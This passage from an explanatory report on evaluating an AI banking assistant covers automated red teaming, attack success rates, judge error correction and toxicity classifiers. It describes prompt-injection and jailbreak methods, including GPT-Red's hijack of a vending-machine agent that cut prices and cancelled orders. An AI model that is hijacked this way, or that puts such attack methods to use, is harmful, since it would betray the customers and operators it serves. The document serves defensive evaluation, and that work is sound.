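| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 | 10 |
| Full method, up to 2,000 prompts | 49 | 6 | 12 |

Without the coverage requirement, the method found almost as many failures, but all of them fell into two categories. A vendor that reported only the total would hide this. Doubling the number of prompts added just two failures, so more prompts would not have made up for a badly directed search.

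The comparison with human experts is weaker evidence. Software uses up queries quickly, while experts may spend most of their time thinking between queries, so the same query limit does not mean equal effort. Also, not every finding would matter to a bank. One case of "data exfiltration" consisted of realistic personal details that the model may have invented.

### Conversations and tool-using agents

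These three experiments mostly scored replies to single prompts. But customers hold conversations, and an assistant that refuses an improper refund at first may grant it ten messages later. In a multi-turn search, the attacker has to choose each message based on the target's earlier replies, and may learn only at the end whether its plan worked. An automated attacker has an advantage over a human one in a test environment because it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different continuation.

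An agent that uses tools is also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, for example through an email or a search result. The judge has to check the agent's actions as well as its words. CART gives agents mock tools and records every action, so testers can observe a dangerous choice without causing harm.

The largest published project of this kind is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained from its model GPT-5.5. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the training as self-play, in which attacker and defender models improve against each other. In a typical exercise, the defender works on an ordinary task, and the attacker can alter one thing the defender will read, such as a web page or file. The attacker's goal might be to make the defender send private data to an outside address. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Training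 rewards the attacker if that version works, and rewards the defender for resisting it and completing the original task. An attack that breaks the rules of the exercise earns no reward.

OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning stage of its main models, far more than a typical vendor could afford. The attacker usually saw the user's latest message, often saw token probabilities, and sometimes saw the full record of what the defender did. A criminal attacking the bank would know less, but a vendor testing its own assistant could give its testers all of this information, except perhaps the token probabilities.

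OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The test covered one agent in one small business, but the bank's assistant would have similar powers over refunds and cards.

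*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports on attacks against OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. As the red-teaming software generated more tests, it covered more combinations of risk and attack strategy. The agent was more vulnerable to attacks from its own internal state than to attacks from its surroundings, so testers who only send messages or plant web pages could miss an important route of attack.

There is less evidence on long conversations. GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks than on planted instructions, and Tava's experiment used only single messages.

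### What the search can miss

#### Repeated variants of one weakness

An attacker rewarded only for success gains little by trying anything else once it finds something that works. Tava measured this effect by training an attacker and a defender together in three runs. At intervals, the attacker wrote eight attempts at each of 26 test goals. An embedding model converted each attempt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and Tava averaged the distances between attempts at the same goal. After 24 updates, the average distance was 37% to 39% lower than for the untrained attacker, while the share of goals the attacker achieved on its first attempt had risen from almost nothing to between 58% and 85%.

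The successful attacks also became more alike in strategy. Early in training, 14% of them presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. By the end, 63% did, although the share varied widely between runs. Part of the measured drop in variety came from the attacks growing longer, since longer texts tend to score as more similar on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the drop was 28% to 32%. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, so an early check would have wrongly suggested that the attacks were becoming more varied.

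Other projects have had the same problem. Wallace and colleagues found that early versions of GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks when trained against a single defender. *AutoPI* (2026) cites PIMiner, a tool in which two of seven strategies supplied about 80% of the examples that the attacker learned from. Variety alone does not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* observes that automated methods often either repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that are ineffective.

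Researchers have tried several ways to make automated red teamers produce more varied attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack would work on all of them. Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for variety, which sometimes improved results on new goals but made training unstable and ruined some runs. The GFlowNets study uses a training method designed to produce attempts in proportion to their scores, so that it can produce several good ones instead of only the best. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind rewards its automated red teamer for using different manipulation techniques and gives no credit for new wording.

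A buyer should ask for coverage alongside the success rate, as *AutoPI* recommends. If a vendor reports 60 successful attacks, the bank should ask how many distinct weaknesses they represent, because one repair might stop 55 of the attacks. But the bank can compare coverage figures from two vendors only if both used the same list of strategies. *AutoPI* notes that the studies it reviews each measure diversity against their own list.

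#### Goals nobody listed

The loop can only choose goals from the set it is given. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, full coverage means that the search found something in each of their six categories. None of these categories concerns a bank giving a customer the wrong deadline for disputing a payment. The judge can narrow the search further. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that an attacker trained with a general content-safety classifier might learn only to provoke swearing, even if the classifier can recognise many other harms.

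#### Attackers weaker than real ones

A low attack success rate may show only that the attacker was weak. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers chose and adjusted an attack for each defence and set no computing limit in advance. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that change how the model's instructions are laid out, a benchmark's stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

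These experiments tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, and they don't show how often ordinary criminals would. Even so, the bank should treat "no successful attacks" as a result for one particular attacker and budget. It should be especially careful if the developer trained the model against the same attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary of that project, reports that the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the chat itself. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and *AutoPI* cites evidence that such training protects least against attacks unlike those used in the training.

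#### Poor coverage of languages

Padmakumar and colleagues did not train or test their attacker specifically for languages other than English, although it wrote some attempts in other languages to disguise them. The GFlowNets study trained an attacker in Turkish as well as English and describes this as new to the research literature, which suggests that little work exists outside English. If a tenth of the bank's customers write in Polish, an English-only search leaves those conversations untested. Translating the prompts only partly solves this, because the judge also has to understand the replies.

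#### Tests that miss the deployed configuration

A search can also attack the bare model instead of the full target system, which can overstate or understate the system's risk. Wallace and colleagues say that one of their tests overstates how often real attackers would succeed because it omits OpenAI's system-level protections. But a bare model cannot pay an improper refund, so a test without the refund tool would miss that failure.

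A close copy of the finished assistant avoids most of these problems. The vending-machine attack shows that results from a good simulation can carry over to the live system. But mock tools may accept requests that the bank's real systems would reject, or reject ones they would accept, so testers should repeat their most serious findings on a test copy connected to realistic account records.

### Human and automated red teams

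Human testers are expensive and slow, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) gives as the main reason for automating red teaming. It is harder to establish whether software is also better at finding failures.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where people practise attacking language models. The researchers' employer, Dreadnode, owns the site. Users who used automation on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Solutions found by hand were quicker, however, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones.

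This was not a controlled experiment. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual sessions eight, so much of the advantage may come from making more attempts. Users who can write such programs may also be more skilled. The times are just as hard to interpret, because people are unlikely to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. The researchers also had to infer from patterns of use which sessions were automated, and they think they misclassified some manual sessions as automated.

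OpenAI reports a larger gap. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier public competition, compared with 13% for the human testers. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model, and part of the difference came from repeated access to it. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it first, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still, so training also helped.

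In this test, people had already chosen the scenarios and goals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not cover. People have also outperformed weaker automation. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who broke the defences in every scenario, while the stored attacks worked in none.

A strong automated attacker may now write better attacks than most people when the goal is well defined and it can make many queries. People are still needed to decide what counts as a failure and to recognise failures nobody expected, which is why it still makes sense to combine manual and automated methods. Mulla and colleagues also recommend a combination, but their data don't show that it works best. Users who mixed methods solved 63% of their challenges, while those who relied entirely on automation solved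 77%. However, users may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, in which case the mixed group faced harder challenges.

Fraud staff and complaints handlers at the bank could write the goals, including failures specific to its products. Software could then try thousands of variations in each of the languages its customers use. Human testers would check the reported successes against the account records, group the ones that share a cause, and spend their remaining time on areas the software had barely tested. The vendor could keep every confirmed attack as a fixed probe and run it again after each change to the assistant. This would show whether an old fault had returned, but a new model may have different weaknesses, so a change of model would also require a new search.

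## What an attack success rate does and does not show

A vendor that has run such a search will probably summarize the results in its bid as one figure, such as "attack success rate: 12%". This is usually the share of attack goals that the judge counted as achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. If at least one attack succeeded on 12 of 100 goals, the vendor can report 12% whether it sent 100 messages or 100,000.

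The bank uses those goals mainly to predict what will happen when somebody attacks the assistant next year, so it reads the figure as an estimate of the probability that an attack will succeed. That probability depends on the goals, the effort the attacker can spend, the system's settings and the criterion for success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers often report rates without making clear which probability they are estimating.

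The number of attempts and the test settings alone can greatly change a model's attack success rate. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, in Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection attack failed on all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures for a product built on that model.

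Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. They give the analogy of a medical study that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one, which would be unfair no matter how many patients enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures what the tester intends.

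A list of goals can fail the validity condition, whatever attacks are used, if some of its prompts don't ask for anything harmful. One widely cited study used 160 "harmful" prompts, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. They found that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. If a model answered all ten, every answer would still count as a successful attack.

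### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose the bank's vendor tries each of 100 goals ten times. It achieves two goals on all ten attempts, eight on five attempts, 20 on one attempt, and 70 on none. The vendor can summarise these results in at least three ways.

| Counting rule | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 1,000 attempts that succeed | 8% | The chance that one attempt at a randomly chosen goal works |
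| Share of goals with at least one success | 30% | The chance that an attacker with ten attempts achieves a goal |
| Share of goals that succeed every time | 2% | The chance that an attack works reliably |

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the strict rule in the last row, under which extra attempts can only lower the rate. Many published studies use the rule in the middle row, under which extra attempts can only raise it.

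The size of that increase can be calculated. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time (p = 0.01) therefore has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

An attack called generation exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its tokens. Its inventors reported in 2023 that it succeeded on 89% of goals against the open model Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, a gradient-based method. They ran GCG's search for 500 steps and judged one reply to the final prompt. For their own attack, they tried 49 settings, drew eight replies at each, and had a scoring model pick the most promising of the 392 replies. Chouldechova and colleagues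 conclude that the two rates estimate different things, so the comparison cannot show which attack is more effective. They suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using the intermediate strings from its search.

They also sent the 160 prompts mentioned above to Llama 2 7B without any attack, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts produced at least one reply that their judge counted as a success. In the original study, the same prompts had a success rate of 31% with one attempt each. The best of 17 specialised attack methods scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. Some sophisticated-looking methods may therefore do no better than repeating the original prompt. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different judges, 2.0 is a very high temperature, and some of the prompts were harmless.

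An average success rate can hide the effect of temperature. In another of their experiments, the success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily. Raising the temperature made some prompts less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they had practically none, and a small chance on each attempt adds up over many attempts.

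For the same reason, putting an average rate into the formula can give the wrong answer. If each of the vendor's goals has a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 98% of them will succeed within 392 attempts. If half have a 2% chance and the rest are impossible, the average is still 1%, but only about half will ever succeed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a test of five malicious tasks on an AI agent. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% chance per attempt, the rate would have passed 98% after five attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

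Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to predict the effect of more attempts. They assume that the chances for individual goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If a test with n attempts per goal gives the rate R(n), the rate for a larger number N is approximately

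R(N) = 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from how often attempts at each goal succeeded. When many goals have almost no chance of success, α is small and the success rate climbs slowly with more attempts. If 40% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts about 70% within 1,000. In the researchers' own tests, such predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average.

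They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the prompt did worse than another attack on the first attempt and better by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal between two jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak that wraps the request in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32% of goals with one reply per goal, while a method that keeps rewording the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 replies. When both were limited to five replies per goal, the story succeeded on 66% and the rewording on 16%. The researchers had also cut the number of starting points for the rewording method, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole change.

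If one bidder reports an attack success rate for single attempts and another reports a rate for 50 attempts, the bank cannot convert one rate into the other without the results for each attack goal.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even when two vendors count attempts in the same way, their judges make mistakes. A judge has a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR), just as a filter does. Here a positive is a reply that the judge counts as a successful attack. Let a be the true rate, the share of replies that really are failures by the assistant. The judge flags a share TPR of those, and a share FPR of the remaining 1 − a. Over many repetitions of the test, the average observed rate is

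E(ASR) = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate from an observed one:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the vendor observes a 12% attack success rate using a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the estimated true rate is (0.12 - 0.05) / (0.90 - 0.05), or about 8.2%. In every 1,000 replies, about 82 would be real failures, and the judge would flag 74 of them. It would also wrongly flag 46 of the 918 acceptable replies, so more than a third of the reported successes would be false alarms.

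*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language-model judges and estimating both error rates from replies whose correct labels are known.

The correction is sensitive to those estimates. If the judge's false positive rate is really 10%, the same observed 12% implies a true rate of 2.5%. A small sample adds more uncertainty. If the 12% came from 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%. After correction, it runs from roughly 2% to 17%, even if the original estimates of the judge's error rates are exactly right.

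A judge's error rates can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The observed rates still average 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable replies, while it catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable replies. The bank would see a gap of 14 points between equally safe products. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found a similar problem in practice, as their judges often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

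Reusing a judge's error rates from one model on another is therefore risky, although it saves a lot of labelling. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on exam answers with known correct labels. In one subject, the judges were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. Using the same error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong ranking of which was more accurate. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR separately for each model. When this difference is small, dividing by it to correct the scores magnifies every other error.

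False alarms distort an attack success rate much more when attacks are repeated. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies has a 92% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 50. The formula above applies to single replies, so it cannot correct a rate that counts an attack as successful when any of 50 attempts succeeds.

Nguyen and colleagues show both effects of repetition in one experiment. They put 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one attempt each, none succeeded. With 100 attempts each, the success rate was 100% according to a judge that looks only for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. One of the researchers read the replies and informally estimated the rate at about 42%. This suggests that repetition exposed many real failures, and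 that the refusal-phrase judge more than doubled the count, including some replies that were incoherent text containing words from the request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the judge's false alarms can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, an attack that samples thousands of replies had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. The vendor could then have a person confirm at least one of them before counting the goal as achieved.

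### Eight judges, one set of replies

The correction also assumes an agreed definition of a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found little sign of agreement. Of these papers, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Many of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on the judge model to decide what was harmful.

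The researchers then tested eight judges from those papers on the same set of replies. They used GCG to put 520 harmful requests to each of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the first author labelled all 1,040 replies. The table below gives each judge's agreement with these labels as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Llama-2 rate | Llama-3 rate | Kappa | Successes missed | False alarms |
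|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
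| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

The rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. A judge can also match the human success rate while mislabelling individual replies. GPT-4o on the 1–5 scale missed 16 successes and counted 16 failures as successes. These 32 errors cancelled out, so its overall rate matched the human figure exactly.

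Two of the eight judges disagreed on which model was more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation rated them the other way round. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama-3 replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 replies, most of them refusals, often because the refusal mentioned bombs or weapons. By the human labels, the difference between the models was small enough to be chance, and the other six judges put the models within one point of each other. After the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, the HarmBench gap could also be chance, but the OpenAI Moderation gap could not. A vendor could still have quoted whichever of the two judges favored the model it had already chosen.

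Flagging a refusal as harmful is plainly a mistake, but other disagreements came from different ideas of harm. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody. Better estimates of error rates cannot settle such a case, because someone first has to decide whether a harmless joke counts as compliance. Someone also has to choose the cutoff score. On the 1–5 scale, the attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did.

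The choice of judge mattered less when the difference between attacks was large. The researchers also tried an attack that alters the model's internal calculations to suppress refusals. Its success rate was far higher than GCG's under all eight judges, ranging from 66% to 97%.

One person supplied all the study's human labels, which covered only the GCG replies and followed a criterion written after a pilot round. The requests were in English and came from one dataset, both target models are old and small, and Llama Guard 3 ran without its usual list of hazard categories. The results show that the choice of judge can reverse a close comparison, but not which judge the bank's vendor should use.

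Other studies confirm that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the replies it judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on 400 labelled replies. The HarmBench classifier was right 88% of the time, and the best judge, JADES, 92%, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. JADES may have had an advantage, since the same researchers created it and the dataset, but it also came first on a second dataset. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell as low as 45% on one model's replies to direct requests. In that study, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. A search that keeps promising replies for the final count also filters out easy refusals. The vendor should therefore measure its judge's error rates on replies that its own search produced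 from its own assistant.

### What no failures in 300 attempts shows

Suppose the vendor reports 300 attempts and no successes. The assistant may be perfectly safe, or it may have a low failure rate and happened not to fail in this test. If it fails on each independent attempt with probability p, it withstands all 300 with probability (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. At any higher failure rate, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance, so the vendor can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

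*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) applies a stricter version of the same calculation to unanimous votes. This version allows for error in both directions, so it halves the 5% to 2.5%. By that standard, the vendor's limit would be about 1.2%.

The calculation requires independent attempts. Thirty goals tried ten times each are not 300 independent attempts, because attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. The calculation also requires a judge that detects successful attacks. If the judge catches 90% of them, the limit rises only to 1.1%. OpenAI Moderation caught 13 of the 48 successful attacks in Wan and colleagues' experiment, and at that detection rate the limit would be 3.7%. A vendor that uses its own filter as the judge may learn even less.

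If the attack success rate were at the 1% limit, about 100 of every 10,000 similar attacks would still succeed, and one person who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. If the vendor drew its 300 messages at random from realistic customer conversations, the result is good evidence about ordinary use. But an adaptive attacker looks for a weakness and then uses it repeatedly, and testing old attacks, however many times, can't establish a limit on the success rate of a new one.

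CAISI's experiment shows how much the success rate can depend on the attack. Its staff and testers from the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks for an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used one set of tasks to develop the attacks and another to test them. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank. Running the existing attack many more times would have made the 11% estimate more precise, but would not have shown that other attacks could succeed far more often.

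Public competitions bring in more attackers with more ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, although some models were far more robust than others. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. The bank's vendor could therefore test its assistant with attacks that have already worked on more robust systems.

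### When an example is enough

Some red teamers would object that these statistics are irrelevant to their job, which is to find faults, not to estimate how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that this is true of much red teaming, which they describe as a type of "existence proof". If a tester gets the assistant to reveal another customer's balance and checks the reply against the account records, the vendor can start repairing the fault without knowing whether the attack works on 2% or 20% of attempts.

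An average can draw attention away from the worst faults. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than most of the other tasks, but a single success would do far more damage. A list of confirmed failures and their consequences may be more useful to the bank than the overall rate.

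Vendors want to claim in a bid that their product has few faults, or fewer than a competitor's, but examples can show only that a fault exists. A vendor that writes "attack success rate down from 12% to 4% since the last release" is reporting a measurement. To support it, the vendor has to show that it used the same goals, number of attempts, settings and success criterion for both releases, checked the judge on replies from both, and ran a new search for attacks on the later one.

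## What toxicity classifiers measure and how they work

Some of the judges that Wan and colleagues compared, such as Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation, also filter content in live products. In both uses, their output depends on what their developers trained them to detect. A filter trained to detect rude language can work perfectly and still pass a polite message that helps a thief empty an account.

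### Toxicity, hate speech and danger

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate online comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the conversation. Perspective also scores narrower attributes, including insult, threat, profanity and identity attack.

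This definition describes the text and predicts its effect on readers. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, and they doubt the prediction. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so such posts evidently keep some people reading. They also point out that the published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the labelling rules let raters apply the label for either reason alone.

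Hate speech attacks people for protected characteristics such as race or religion, and it can do so without rude words. Offensive language offends its readers, even if it attacks nobody. Whether a text is dangerous depends on what could happen if somebody acts on it, and whether it breaches a policy depends on a particular organisation's rules. The messages below, invented for the bank's assistant, show how much these categories can differ.

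| Message | Toxic? | Hate speech? | Dangerous? | Against the bank's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: "You idiots have lost my card again" | Yes | No | No | No, customers may complain |
| Customer: "This bloody app has crashed again" | Barely, though it may offend | No | No | No |
| Customer reports that a cashier called him a racial slur, and repeats the word | No | No | No | No, and staff need to read it |
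| Customer courteously suggests refusing loans to members of one religion | Arguable | Yes | Not directly | Yes |
| Assistant politely advises reading a one-time passcode to a caller | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A toxicity classifier may well block the complaint about the cashier and pass the advice about the passcode, partly because these models rely heavily on particular words. Detoxify is a set of free classifiers from Unitary, a content-moderation company. Its developers report in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7% for toxicity, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid".

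Researchers have often used toxicity scores as a proxy for something else, such as hate speech or the safety of a language model, but they can be a very poor proxy. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress poorly matched human judgements of political incivility at every threshold. A vendor's report of "toxicity below 1%" is therefore little evidence of whether its assistant gives dangerous advice.

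### From a comment to an action

Building a toxicity classifier starts with people rating comments. A typical example is Civil Comments, a public dataset that Jigsaw labelled and used in a competition. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) report in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that it contains about 1.8 million comments from online forums. Raters marked each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the labels combine the ratings of up to ten people, although some comments went to many more.

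The next step is to combine the ratings into one label. Hugging Face's *civil comments* describes the label as the fraction of raters who assigned the attribute, so a comment that seven of ten people call toxic gets 0.7. A yes-or-no label would record the comment as toxic and lose the three dissenting opinions. The fraction measures agreement, not severity. A remark that all ten raters find mildly rude gets 1.0, while a veiled threat that only six recognise gets 0.6.

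The developer then trains a model to predict the labels. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a model with 102 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. They first trained it to fill in gaps in a large collection of comments and web text, which gave it a general grasp of language. They then trained it on 38 million human-labelled records, most heavily in English. At this stage, software compares the model's score p with the label y, using a formula called cross-entropy loss:

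loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. For a comment labelled 0.7, the loss is 0.93 if the model gives a score of 0.95, and 0.69 if it gives 0.5. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the score is 0.7. With fractional labels, training therefore pushes each score towards the share of raters who would call the comment toxic. For a comment that no rater has seen, the score is an estimate based on similar comments.

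The product compares the score with a threshold and takes some action. Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, set a default threshold of 0.8 for Perspective's scores. A reply in Detoxify's GitHub discussion suggests starting at 0.7 but adds that the right value depends on how well the user can tolerate each kind of error. The action matters as much as the threshold. The bank's assistant could end the conversation when a message scores above 0.95 and pass messages scoring between 0.65 and 0.95 to staff. A wrongly flagged customer would then usually wait a little longer instead of losing access to help.

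### What a score of 0.8 means

Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, said that if "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, then eight out of ten people would perceive it as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading, saying that the score corresponds neither to agreement among raters nor to severity, and that Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Training on fractional labels can push a model's scores towards the level of agreement among raters, but it does not guarantee that the published score reflects agreement on new text.

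A vendor is more likely to want the probability that a flagged message really is toxic. A score gives this probability directly only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are toxic by an agreed standard. A classifier can be calibrated on one collection of messages and badly wrong on another. Suppose it is calibrated on a set that is half toxic, and that a share π of the bank's messages is toxic. If toxic and harmless messages each resemble those in the original set, a score of s corresponds to a probability of

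sπ / [sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)]

Raters judged 8% of the comments in the Civil Comments dataset toxic. If a classifier is calibrated on data that is half toxic, a score of 0.8 means a comment has an 80% chance of being toxic. If only the share of toxic comments changes, the same score means a chance of about 26% at the Civil Comments rate, and about 4% when 1% of messages are toxic.

A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes a warning in OpenAI's documentation against interpreting its moderation scores as probabilities. The vendor can check whether its own product's scores work as probabilities by having people label a random sample of real messages with scores near 0.8. If about 160 of 200 are abusive, the bank can read 0.8 as a probability for that kind of traffic. The vendor would need to repeat the check for each new version of the classifier.

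### False alarms when harm is rare

The rarity of harmful messages also affects what share of flags are false alarms. Suppose the bank's customers send 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. With a true positive rate of 0.90, the filter flags 900 of the harmful messages. With a false positive rate of 0.05, it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%. If staff spend one minute on each flag, the review takes 97.5 hours.

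In general, where π is the share of messages that are harmful,

precision = TPR·π / [TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)]

The same filter would have a precision of 61% on traffic that was 8% harmful, and 95% on a test set that was half harmful. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 95% precision for a filter that will be wrong about most of the bank customers it flags. To avoid this problem, the bank can ask for the true and false positive rates and calculate the precision using its own estimate of π.

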